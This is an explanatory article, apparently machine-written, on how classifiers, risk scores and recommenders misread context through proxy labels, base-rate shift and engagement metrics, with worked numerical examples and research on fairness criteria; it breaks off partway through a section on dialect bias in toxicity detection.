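# How AI classifiers and recommenders misread context, and the unfair decisions that follow

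## How context is lost between a model's objective and a decision

Classifiers, risk predictors and recommenders are programs that turn a record of a person, a text or an item into a label, a number or a place in a list. Banks use them to screen loan applicants, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and social media companies to remove abuse and to order the posts in a feed. Engineers build most of them with machine learning, in which a program finds a rule that fits past examples instead of an engineer writing the rule by hand. The rule can fit those examples very well and still produce a label or score that means something different in the setting where people act on it. For example, a classifier may label a joke as a threat, or a risk predictor may give a patient who cannot afford treatment the score of a healthy one. Such errors result from lost context, meaning facts about the speaker,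 person, place, time or purpose that change what an input or an output means.

### From examples to a decision

Take an invented comment. Ana's sister posts an old school photograph of the two of them, and Ana writes underneath, "I am going to kill you for this." The platform runs a classifier that looks for threats. To build it, engineers collected several hundred thousand old comments as examples and paid raters to attach a label to each one: 1 for a threat, 0 for anything else. The raters saw the text alone. The engineers then chose an objective, the quantity that training makes as large or as small as possible. A common choice is the squared difference between the model's score r(x) for a comment x and the recorded label y, added up over all n examples:

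(r(x₁) − y₁)² + (r(x₂) − y₂)² + … + (r(xₙ) − yₙ)²

Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that the best score for this objective across a whole population is the share of positive cases among all items with the same recorded features, P(Y = 1 | X = x). Real models only approximate this score, because no data set has enough examples of every combination of features.

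To turn scores into decisions, the company picks a threshold and hides every comment that scores above it. If wrongly hiding a comment is as bad as missing a threat, the best threshold is 0.5. If the company counts wrongly hiding a comment as four times as bad, hiding a comment with score r has an expected loss of 4(1 − r) and leaving it up has an expected loss of r, so hiding is better only when r is above 0.8. Ana's comment scores 0.9, so the platform hides it and puts a strike on her account. Three strikes lead to a suspension.

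A risk predictor uses the same method to predict a future outcome. A hospital that wants to know who will need extra care next year takes the records of earlier patients as examples and labels each with what the records show twelve months later, rather than with a rater's judgment. This method assumes that acting on the prediction does not change the outcome, as Barocas and colleagues explain in *Classification*. A school violates that assumption whenever it predicts that a student will drop out and then finds that student a tutor.

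A recommender also scores items, but it does so for one viewer at a time and usually sorts them instead of applying a cut-off. For each post that could appear in a cousin's feed, the system estimates how likely the cousin is to click, reply or keep watching. It multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the products and puts the posts with the highest totals on top. The labels come from logs of what earlier viewers did, which companies call engagement. Say that Ana's comment, before the classifier caught it, drew eleven replies from acquaintances who took it seriously and were worried. The logs record worried and delighted replies as the same event, so the thread rises in the ranking.

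Each step here worked as designed. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that higher predictive accuracy does not by itself lead to good outcomes when people use the predictions to make decisions.

### Four points of loss

Context is lost most simply when a fact that would change the correct reading never enters the input. Ana's classifier receives her words but not the photograph or the fact that the two women are sisters. Hand-written rules can fail in the same way. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the textbook, Barocas and colleagues retell the case of a system that assessed ill people for a state-provided caregiver. The system had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because they were an amputee, which was literally true but misleading about their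 need for care.

*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, attributed failures of this sort to a general inability of machines to interpret context. That diagnosis is now dated, since current language models can interpret a good deal of context when the text includes it. But even a more capable model cannot recover a fact that nobody gives it, though a designer could let the model request it.

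Target mismatch occurs when the target, which is what the labels measure, differs from what the decision needs. A model can predict such a target well and still be a poor basis for the decision. If a hospital tries to find its sickest patients by ranking people by predicted spending, a sick man who skips appointments because he cannot pay the bus fare ranks near the bottom. Institutions often choose a target because the data already exist. Police departments have records of arrests but no complete record of crimes, so arrests serve as a proxy for crimes. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas and colleagues caution that if the hospital's real aim was to cut spending, its target matched its aim. The patient's objection is then to the aim itself, and a better label would not resolve it.

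Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a hospital that X-rays every arriving patient might develop a pneumonia model and give it to a village clinic that X-rays only the seriously ill.

Context can be lost after the model has finished, when people read more into a label or score than it supports. A head teacher might take a dropout score of 0.7 as a finding about one girl's motivation and remove her from the examination class. At best the score is calibrated, meaning that seven in ten of all the pupils who scored 0.7 left school. Barocas and colleagues warn in *Classification* against reading such a figure as an individual's probability, because calibration describes everyone who shares the score and need not hold in any smaller group. Suppose a quarter of those pupils look after a sick parent and 40 percent of them leave,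 while 80 percent of the rest leave. The overall rate is still 70 percent, so the score remains calibrated.

Real cases often combine these problems. If a court buys a score built on arrests in another state, the score already has a target mismatch and probably a domain shift. A judge who then reads the score as a measure of how dangerous the defendant is adds a misread output.

### How a misreading differs from ordinary error

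Many classifier errors have nothing to do with context, such as those caused by a tired rater pressing the wrong key or a smudged scan. These errors affect people at random, and more or cleaner data usually reduces them. Errors from lost context recur for everyone in the same position. Suppose that of 100 comments with Ana's exact words, 90 are real threats and 10 are jokes between relatives. Because the input is identical, the best possible score for each comment is 0.9, and with a threshold of 0.8 the platform hides all ten jokes. A million more examples of the same kind would not change that score. If the input also included whether the two people are family, the classifier could score the ten jokes separately, possibly close to zero.

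Lost context is hard to separate from ordinary prediction error, because any prediction from past cases groups a person with others who share some recorded traits. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a highly skilled driver who pays more for insurance because the car is a bright red sports car, a type with many accidents. However many facts a model uses, there is always another that would have helped someone. A wrong answer is therefore not enough to show that context was lost. There must also be a specific missing fact, and errors must be concentrated among the people it applies to.

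In *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996) used the word "bias" only for technology that "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. Their definition excludes systematic errors that have no unfair outcome and injustices that happen once by accident.

### Unfair to a group, unfair to a person

Researchers usually look for unfairness between groups by counting the decisions made about each group. Suppose the platform's users belong to two language communities, and investigators who know the people involved check the classifier's decisions on 1,000 comments from each. The counts are invented, but the formulas are the standard ones collected in *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022).

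| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats flagged (true positives, TP) | 160 | 40 |
| Threats missed (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless comments flagged (false positives, FP) | 80 | 95 |
| Harmless comments left alone (true negatives, TN) | 720 | 855 |
| True positive rate, TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all comments flagged | 24% | 13.5% |
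| Positive predictive value (PPV), TP / (TP + FP) | 67% | 30% |

Equalized odds requires the same true and false positive rates in both groups, and this classifier meets it exactly. It fails demographic parity, which requires flagging the same share of comments in each group, and equal PPV, which requires the same share of flags to be correct in each group. A flagged comment is harmless one time in three in community A and seven times in ten in community B. The cause is the difference in base rates, the share of comments that are threats, which is 20 percent in A and 5 percent in B.

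When base rates differ, no imperfect classifier of practical use can satisfy all of these criteria at once. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, count this conflict among the field's built-in limits. Someone has to choose which criteria to meet, and mathematics alone can't settle that choice. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that it depends on the use. An employer who wrongly passes an applicant at the résumé stage loses a little time on an interview, while a wrongly rejected applicant gets no further consideration. In criminal justice, a false positive may be the worse error because it keeps a person locked up.

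The counts are also accurate only if the labels reflect the context. If the company had checked its classifier against raters who saw only text, it would have recorded each flagged family joke as a correctly caught threat, and the false positive rate would have looked lower than it was. Buyl and De Bie raise the same problem with arrests, since nobody can compute unbiased error rates for a model that predicts crime without an unbiased record of who committed a crime.

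Narayanan, one of the textbook's three authors, has since taken a harder line. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that critics should judge harm within the organisation that uses the system. The table partly supports this. It doesn't show whether a person whose comment was hidden was briefly annoyed or lost an account with ten years of photographs. But it does show that a flag in community B is usually wrong, which an organisation wouldn't know without counting the errors.

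Equal rates across groups do little to show that a decision about any one person was fair. Carey and Wu note that group statistics give guarantees only to the "average" member of a group. An individual can still object to the basis of the decision. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?* Barocas and colleagues imagine a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach is consistent but arbitrary, because the colour does nothing to help the team win. Machine learning can also rely on a poor basis for decisions, even though training gives weight only to what predicts the target. For example, sophisticated vocabulary can predict the marks that teachers give to essays, but it is a bad substitute for checking whether an essay is coherent and true.

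Another complaint is that the person had no chance to explain. The designers of an automated system decide in advance which facts count, whereas a clerk can listen to a fact that the form has no field for. Errors may also go uncorrected, because an applicant who could tell a loan officer that the credit file is wrong may have no way to do so in an online application. Both complaints can be valid even when the prediction turns out to be right.

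### Emergent bias, and the traps of framing and portability

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, distinguishes three kinds of bias. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers. Technical bias comes from the limits of tools and from forcing human matters into computable form. Emergent bias arises only in a context of use, typically after the design is complete, when the users, their values or the state of knowledge change. Friedman and colleagues illustrated emergent bias with American educational software built around competitive games, which put pupils from cultures that prize cooperation at a disadvantage although nobody had altered the program.

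In *Unfit for intended use*, Wagstaff (2025) trained several classifiers on a standard collection of single handwritten digits and then tested them on five-digit US postal codes. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, read 97.93 percent of single digits and 93.00 percent of the codes correctly. A deeper neural network read 98.79 and 97.01 percent correctly. Error rates varied by region, and the two models did worst in different places. Single digits carry no geographic information, but the first digits of a postal code stand for a region, so a model that is weak on one digit makes more errors in one part of the country. Wagstaff assembled the codes from separate digits with artificially regular spacing, so the rates on real envelopes would differ, but the mechanism would be the same.

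A higher average score can hide greater bias. Wagstaff also cites work on diagnosing Alzheimer's from brain scans in which a model adapted from one trained on general photographs averaged 92.3 percent, compared with 91.7 percent for a model trained from scratch. The adapted model had three times the gender bias and five times the age bias.

Selbst and colleagues described five "traps", habits of designers that let such faults through. All five come from abstraction, the computer scientist's practice of treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs. Three concern the belief that a formula can capture fairness, the way a new tool changes the behaviour of people around it, and the assumption that the answer must be a technology. The other two, the framing trap and the portability trap, bear most directly on lost context.

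Designers fall into the framing trap when they promise fairness for a whole system but model only part of it. Selbst and colleagues distinguish three frames, each broader than the last. In the algorithmic frame, engineers take the inputs and labels as given and ask how well the model connects them. Fairness cannot be defined in this frame. In the data frame, engineers also question the inputs and labels, and they can compare groups. Most research on fair machine learning uses this frame. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the output.

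Selbst and colleagues give the example of the score that American courts use before trial to estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear. A vendor may guarantee that, with the recommended thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay under some figure. But the judge decides on release, bail or detention, and judges follow such scores unevenly. Suppose the tool recommends release for 70 percent of both Black and white defendants, and a judge overrides 30 percent of those recommendations for Black defendants and 10 percent for white defendants. The release rates become 49 and 63 percent, so the guarantee does not prevent unequal treatment even though the tool worked as promised. These numbers are invented, but an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, reported by Buyl and De Bie, gives some support for their direction. Participants who had seen an algorithm's risk estimate tended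 to rate Black defendants as riskier than the estimate and white defendants as less risky. As a modest remedy, Selbst and colleagues propose drawing the boundary of the system to include at least one social element, such as the judge, as well as the technical one.

A designer who follows this advice runs into the portability trap, the harm caused by reusing a solution designed for one social setting in another. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages this habit because the software handles predicting reoffending, loan default and poor job performance as the same task. But a model built around a particular court's judges and rules fits that court and may not suit another. Selbst and colleagues add that the problem can arise between two court districts, not only between hiring and sentencing, because local concerns about fairness may differ enough. They also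 doubt that the usual statistical methods for adapting a model to new data are sufficient. These methods represent a change of context as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels, but much of what differs between two institutions appears in neither.

The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed, which failed in West Africa. The engineers had considered different standards for electric ports, but not how rural villages might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity.

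Selbst and colleagues conclude that moving a system to a new setting will "almost always" undo its fairness. They argue from theory and from cases such as Akrich's, neither of which provides a failure rate. Buyl and De Bie cite narrower evidence from industry, where practitioners who tried off-the-shelf fairness toolkits found them hard to adapt to their own models and uses.

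## What theory says about proxies, changing populations and inconsistent choices

Researchers can use formal models to prove narrow claims from stated assumptions, but the claim that moving a system to a new setting almost always undoes its fairness is too broad to prove. Some of the results look odd at first, but they must be true if the assumptions are. For example, a better prediction can lead to a worse decision.

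### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

Take again the hospital that ranks patients by predicted spending to find the sickest, and suppose it has a limited number of places in a care programme. Let need be the cost of the care a patient ought to get next year, and let access be the share of that care the patient actually gets. Then:

spending = access × need

Suppose access is 1.0 for everyone in group A and 0.7 for everyone in group B, perhaps because people in group B live far from a clinic or lose a day's pay when they visit one. Suppose also that the hospital predicts spending perfectly and sets the cut-off at $10,000. A patient in group A qualifies with a need of $10,000, but a patient in group B qualifies only when 0.7 × need reaches $10,000, which means a need of $14,286, or about 43 percent more. This percentage is the same at any cut-off, because 1/0.7 is about 1.43.

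Greater accuracy can't repair this, because the predictor has no error left to remove. For an ordinary, imperfect predictor, the error about need splits into two parts:

score − need = (score − spending) + (spending − need)

More data and better software shrink the first bracket, but the second remains −0.3 × need for every patient in group B, whatever the hospital does to its model. Deleting group membership from the inputs doesn't help either, because a model that predicts everyone's spending correctly has to reproduce the effect of access through other inputs, such as postcode or past bills.

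The economics lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) define this problem in general terms and call it label bias. A proxy can equal the true quantity on average over the whole population and still be too low for one group and too high for another. In the hospital example, if the groups are the same size and equally sick on average, average access is 0.85. Dividing all spending by 0.85 makes the overall average match need exactly, but it overstates need in group A by 18 percent and understates it in group B by 18 percent.

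The score passes the usual fairness checks. Patients from both groups with a score of $10,000 go on to spend $10,000, so the score is calibrated in each group. Its error rates against recorded spending are zero for everyone, so it also satisfies equalized odds. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes mismeasured proxies as a source of bias that is distinct from others and harder to detect. Autor reprints the conclusion of a 2019 study of one American health-cost algorithm, that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

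The example depends on access differing between the groups. If access were 0.7 for everyone, spending would understate all needs but rank patients correctly. If access varied among patients independently of group, the gap between groups would disappear, but a patient with poor access would still lose a place to someone less sick.

A hospital that knew the two access figures could lower the cut-off for group B to $7,000. But it would have to measure need to estimate access, and it could then use that measure to train a model on need directly. A separate cut-off also treats everyone in group B as having the same access, so a member with full access would qualify with a need of only $7,000.

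Another option is to test the model against several proxies. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) starts from the situation most institutions face, where nobody can observe the ideal target but several imperfect proxies are available. It warns that results can depend heavily on which proxy the evaluator picks, and that the evaluator may approve a model that mainly predicts something it should not, such as race. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) counts it as evidence of validity when a court tool's results hold for more than one outcome, such as rearrest and failure to appear. Such agreement protects against the quirks of a single proxy, but not against a cause that the proxies share. If the hospital checked spending against the number of appointments, the two would agree because the long journey to the clinic reduces both.

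### When extra information makes the decision worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model more inputs can make it worse when its target is a proxy. Engineers commonly give a model every input they have because they expect useful inputs to improve it and training to ignore the rest.

Their main example concerns arrests, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offences in a heavily patrolled district and one in ten in a lightly patrolled district. If one person from each district has two past arrests, the person from the heavily patrolled district has probably committed about 10 offences and the other about 20. Suppose also that people drift towards the average, so that each person's offences next year fall halfway between their past number and a general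 average of 10. The person from the heavily patrolled district would then have 10 expected offences and 2 expected arrests, and the other would have 15 expected offences and 1.5 expected arrests.

A model that uses only the arrest records must give both people the same score. Adding the district makes its arrest predictions more accurate, but it then ranks the person who will commit fewer offences as the greater risk.

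The theorem covers any proxy and any added input. Let X be the existing inputs and Z the new one. Compare the best predictor of the proxy from X alone with the best predictor from X and Z together. Adding Z changes the average squared error on the true outcome by

G − 2C

where a positive result means that the error grows. G is the amount by which Z reduces squared error on the proxy, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the larger model's score and the true outcome among people with the same X, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The new input therefore helps only if C is more than half of G. The gain on the proxy counts against the larger model because Z makes the scores vary more, and extra variation does harm unless it follows the truth. In the arrest example C is negative, since the higher score goes to the person who offends less.

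The theorem has an exception when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, such as a tired rater's slips. In that case, extra inputs generally improve predictions of both the proxy and the outcome.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests from one American county between 2013 and 2019. Actual offending is not recorded, so the arrest data cannot show how district relates to offending among people of the same age and arrest history. They therefore simulated offending under a range of assumptions about that relation. Leaving the district out of the model gave a higher AUROC when they assumed a negative relation, and including it gave a higher one when they assumed a sufficiently positive relation.

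Synthetic health records, built to resemble those of real patients, contained both spending and illness. They allowed a more direct check, without assumptions about how the true outcome behaves. Two models predicted spending. The smaller used 128 inputs on current health, and the larger used 150, including past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients.

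Adding people to the training data can backfire, just as adding inputs can. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that in some experiments where a disadvantaged group's labels were fairly weakly biased, the group did better when the training data excluded it entirely. Without label bias, underrepresentation had no clear effect on fairness.

The hospital example suggests a reason. A model trained only on group A learns to connect each diagnosis with the spending of people who have full access to care, which equals their need. It therefore gives group B about the right scores too. Once the engineers add group B's records, the model learns to lower the score by 30 percent wherever the inputs reveal that a patient belongs to group B. This explanation depends on diagnoses being equally complete in both groups, but people who seldom see a doctor may well have fewer of their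 conditions diagnosed.

### Base rates that change by different amounts

Even a model with the right target can become unfair when the population changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyses the case where the share of people with the predicted outcome may rise or fall by different amounts in different groups. Within each group, people with the outcome have the same mix of features as before, and so do people without it. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | A) may change while P(X | Y, A) stays fixed, for features X, outcome Y and group A. For example, a disease might spread faster in one community than in another while its symptoms stay the same.

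Two formulas follow from counting flags. Let π be a group's base rate, and let TPR and FPR be its true and false positive rates. Real cases make up a share π of the group, and the model flags a share TPR of them. Everyone else makes up 1 − π, and the model flags a share FPR of them. So:

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

For example, a model could have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups, with a base rate of 10 percent in each. Of every 1,000 people in either group, 100 have the disease and the model flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy people. That makes 170 flags, a flag rate of 17 percent, and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80/170, or 0.47. Because the base rates are equal, the model meets all three of equalized odds, demographic parity and equal PPV.

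Now suppose a vaccination campaign cuts group B's base rate to 2 percent. Of every 1,000 people in group B, 20 have the disease and the model flags 16 of them, along with 98 of the 980 healthy people. The flag rate is 11.4 percent and the PPV is 16/114, or 0.14. Although the model hasn't changed, a flag in group B is now right about one time in seven, down from almost half the time.

Equalized odds still holds, and Asiaee and Aryan prove that it always will under their assumption. The score depends only on a person's features and group. If sick people in group B have the same mix of features as before, the same share of them scores above the threshold, so the true positive rate can't change. The same goes for healthy people and the false positive rate. Each group's AUROC also stays the same.

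This is an advantage for an institution that has chosen equalized odds as its standard. It also means an auditor who monitors only error rates would see no change in group B, even though six of every seven people flagged there are now healthy.

Demographic parity is much more fragile. By the flag-rate formula, each percentage point of change in the base rate moves the flag rate by TPR − FPR points, which is 0.7 here. Group B's base rate fell by 8 points, so its flag rate fell by 5.6. The impossibility theorem concerns a model that satisfies demographic parity both before and after the base rates change. Either the model is useless, with TPR equal to FPR in every group, or the changes in the two base rates satisfy

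(change in A) / (change in B) = (TPR − FPR in B) / (TPR − FPR in A)

If the model is equally informative in both groups, parity continues to hold only when the two base rates change by the same number of percentage points. Changing by the same proportion is not enough. For example, if base rates of 20 and 10 percent both halve, they fall by 10 and 5 points, which breaks parity. When only one group's base rate changes, as in the vaccination example, no model that is informative about that group can keep parity.

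The same fall in the base rate can remove most of a flag's PPV when a condition is rare but hardly change it when the condition is common. When group B's base rate fell from 10 to 2 percent, PPV dropped by 33 percentage points. The same 8-point fall, from 50 to 42 percent, would have lowered it only from 0.89 to 0.85.

A change in the mix of groups has a different effect. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, study populations in which one group becomes a larger share of the total while each group stays the same internally. Suppose a model selects 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. As the second group's share grows, the overall selection rate falls from 80 toward 40 percent, but the gap between the groups stays at 40 percentage points. A town whose population is changing therefore needs to know whether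 the condition has become more or less common within each group, as well as which groups are growing.

### Correcting for new base rates

Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction for institutions that have to meet demographic parity. It needs no new labels and begins by estimating each group's new base rate from unlabelled records. One way to do this is to solve the flag-rate formula for the base rate. If the model now flags 11.4 percent of group B, the group's base rate must be (0.114 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 2 percent.

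The method next adjusts the scores with Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of disease for everyone in a group by the group's new base-rate odds divided by its old ones. In group B, the base-rate odds fell from 1:9 to 1:49, so a score of 0.50 becomes about 0.16. The method then searches for the thresholds, one per group, that equalize the flag rates with the lowest estimated error.

The table gives averages from a simulated test in which one group's base rate rose from 30 to 50 percent and the other's fell from 50 to 30 percent. The error-rate gap is the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates.

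| Method | Accuracy | Flag-rate gap | Error-rate gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, unchanged | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| New thresholds only | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| Full correction | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |

The correction nearly closes the flag-rate gap and lowers accuracy by less than two points. It also makes the error-rate gap about five times as large and widens the PPV gap. The new thresholds produce most of the benefit, and the adjusted scores add little to parity. On census income data, with sex as the group, the full method reduced the flag-rate gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 0.846 to 0.821.

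In the vaccination example, parity would require the hospital to raise group B's flags from 114 to 170 per 1,000 people. Only four sick people in group B remain unflagged, so at least 52 of the 56 additional people flagged would be healthy. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a free check-up, but much less so if it leads to an invasive test or a higher insurance premium.

Asiaee and Aryan built the simulated and census populations so that their assumption held. These tests confirm that the algebra and the estimates work, but not that real populations change in this way. The correction also requires the institution to know each person's group when it uses the model, which the law or privacy concerns may prevent.

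### When the features change meaning

None of these guarantees holds if the same features start to mean something different. Suppose that in the training data only people with symptoms had blood tests, so the model treats a recent test as a sign of disease. A charity then sends a van offering free tests to group B's neighbourhoods. Healthy people there now have tests on file, and the false positive rate in group B rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the model no longer satisfies equalized odds.

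The correction would make things worse. The model now flags 31 percent of group B, although only 2 percent have the disease. Solving the old formula backwards gives (0.31 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 30 percent, so the hospital would conclude that the disease is fifteen times as common as it is. The hospital cannot tell from the flag rate alone whether there is an outbreak or just a popular testing van. It could tell from a sample of newly diagnosed cases, but the method was appealing because it didn't need one.

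Asiaee and Aryan consider their assumption most plausible when the underlying risk changes but the link between features and outcomes does not. They list credit risk as a possible use, but the assumption seems less secure there than for disease. A recession would have to multiply the odds of default by the same factor for every type of applicant in a group. If a large employer closes and ruins people with spotless credit files, defaulters start to look more like everyone else, and the true positive rate falls.

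Proxies add a further difficulty. Suppose the label is arrest, and police in one district begin arresting people for minor offences. The base rate of arrest rises even if behaviour stays the same, and the people arrested now include many with no previous record. Because the features of positive cases have changed along with the base rate, the invariance theorem no longer applies.

### When behaviour is a poor guide to wishes

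Recommenders use behaviour as a proxy for what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. This excludes the advertising motive that critics often blame for bad feeds, since a platform earns more when people stay longer. The platform in the model can observe only engagement, measured as the number of items a user views in a session. The paper compares it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

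In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. With probability p, the impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to leave. The considered self gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and that interest continues after each item with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

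A session therefore has two phases. While the considered self is interested, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once that interest ends, the impulsive self may keep the session going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

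The considered self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects negative welfare. We can compare four feeds with W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | v | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 2/3 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Padded | 0 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |

All three changes double the average session. One doubles the user's welfare and another halves it, but a platform that measures only average session length cannot tell them apart. The padded feed harms the user even without any impulsive behaviour, much like a series of long instructional videos for a job that one short video could have explained.

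If the platform keeps making the feed harder to put down, sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.8. At that point the user views six items on average and gets zero welfare. If p rises any further, the app is no longer worth opening and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare. They suggest that this could explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

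Appealing to impulse can help users up to a point if more compelling items are also somewhat better. Suppose v = 3 + p, with q still at 0.5. Welfare then rises from 4 to about 4.2 as p goes from 0 to 0.29, and falls after that. Sessions keep lengthening until p is about 0.85, by which point welfare has dropped to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues also describe in general how the content that maximizes engagement differs from the content that maximizes welfare. If the first produces strictly more engagement and the second strictly more welfare, then the first has either a higher p than the second, or a higher q together with a lower v.

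A companion theorem gives conditions under which optimizing for engagement is nearly harmless. Suppose p never exceeds a small number a, and every feed's average value lies within b of some figure v₀. Maximizing engagement then costs the user at most

2b × (session length at the best feed for the user) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.05, b = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and a best session of two items, the loss is at most 0.56, compared with welfare of about 4. So if a platform's content is of similar value and easy to stop using, its engagement figures are a reasonable guide to welfare.

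The harm can fall unevenly on users. Suppose Ben has little else to do this evening, so W = 1, while Carla's free time is worth twice as much to her, so W = 2. On the starting feed in the table, both view two items, and Ben's welfare is 4 while Carla's is 2. The platform then makes the feed harder to put down, with p = 2/3. Ben now views four items and his welfare falls to 2. Carla would expect a welfare of −2, so she leaves and no longer appears in the session data. Total views are still four and the average session among remaining users has doubled, but total welfare has dropped from 6 to 2.

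A platform can look for such cases if it collects data beyond session lengths. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many people choose to open the app and surveying users after sessions of different lengths. If reported satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop using.

Break reminders are another test, because many users who leave when they see one may have stayed only on impulse. In the model, a break is an item that has no value and hardly ever ends the user's interest. Replacing a fifth of the items in the harder-to-put-down feed with breaks shortens the average session from 4 items to about 3.6 and raises welfare from 2 to about 2.4. On the starting feed, where nobody is stuck, the same change lowers welfare from 4 to 3.5.

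The model treats what a person wants on reflection as what they really want. That is a philosophical choice, and someone who enjoys an aimless evening of videos could reject it. The model also assumes that users can accurately predict how much they will get from a visit, that their tastes don't change with use, and that items are independent of one another. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their model leaves out habit formation, which may play a major part in overuse.

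*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the model to users who think about later sessions. The considered self decides whether to engage, and the impulsive self determines for how long. These users can try to steer the algorithm towards their own interests, and the paper examines how much foresight they need to succeed. Someone who gives little weight to the future has little reason to skip a tempting video tonight for a better feed next month.

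### Possible failures and frequent ones

Theory can show that a failure is possible and under what conditions it occurs, but measurement is needed to find how often those conditions hold and how much harm results. The access figure of 0.7 was invented, and with 0.98 the extra need required of group B would be about 2 percent instead of 43 percent. A hospital can find its own figure only by recording patients' health as well as their bills. Measured failures of models in new populations often involve changes in both base rates and features, and finding how much each contributed requires labelled cases from the new site. For feeds, estimating p requires audits and experiments that ask people what they wanted as well as recording what they did.

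## Controlled tests of systems that label language

Text is convenient for testing whether systems miss context, because researchers can change a post's supposed author while keeping its words the same, or change its dialect while keeping its meaning. Researchers have also compared systems' labels with the judgments of the community a post comes from. These tests have found large errors. They have also found effective remedies, mostly for cases where the fact a system missed was in the text.

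### Dialect in the labels

Perspective API, a toxicity scorer that the Google affiliate Jigsaw offered to websites, once gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 percent. The two sentences mean the same thing in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans though not exclusive to them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used this pair in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* to introduce a problem they traced to training labels.

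Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. Paid raters had labelled both. Sap and colleagues used a tool that estimates dialect from word choice. The more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely raters were to have labelled it "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger (0.35). The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection.

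| | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Smaller collection: tweets rated not offensive that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Larger collection: tweets rated not abusive that the classifier called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

On the smaller collection, the classifier was more accurate for AAE tweets, yet it wrongly flagged nearly half of the inoffensive ones. Its total error on AAE tweets was 5.7 percent, so inoffensive tweets can have made up at most about one in eight of the AAE tweets tested. The collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, and raters labelled most of the AAE results offensive. If they mislabelled any harmless AAE tweets, the true false positive rate would be even higher.

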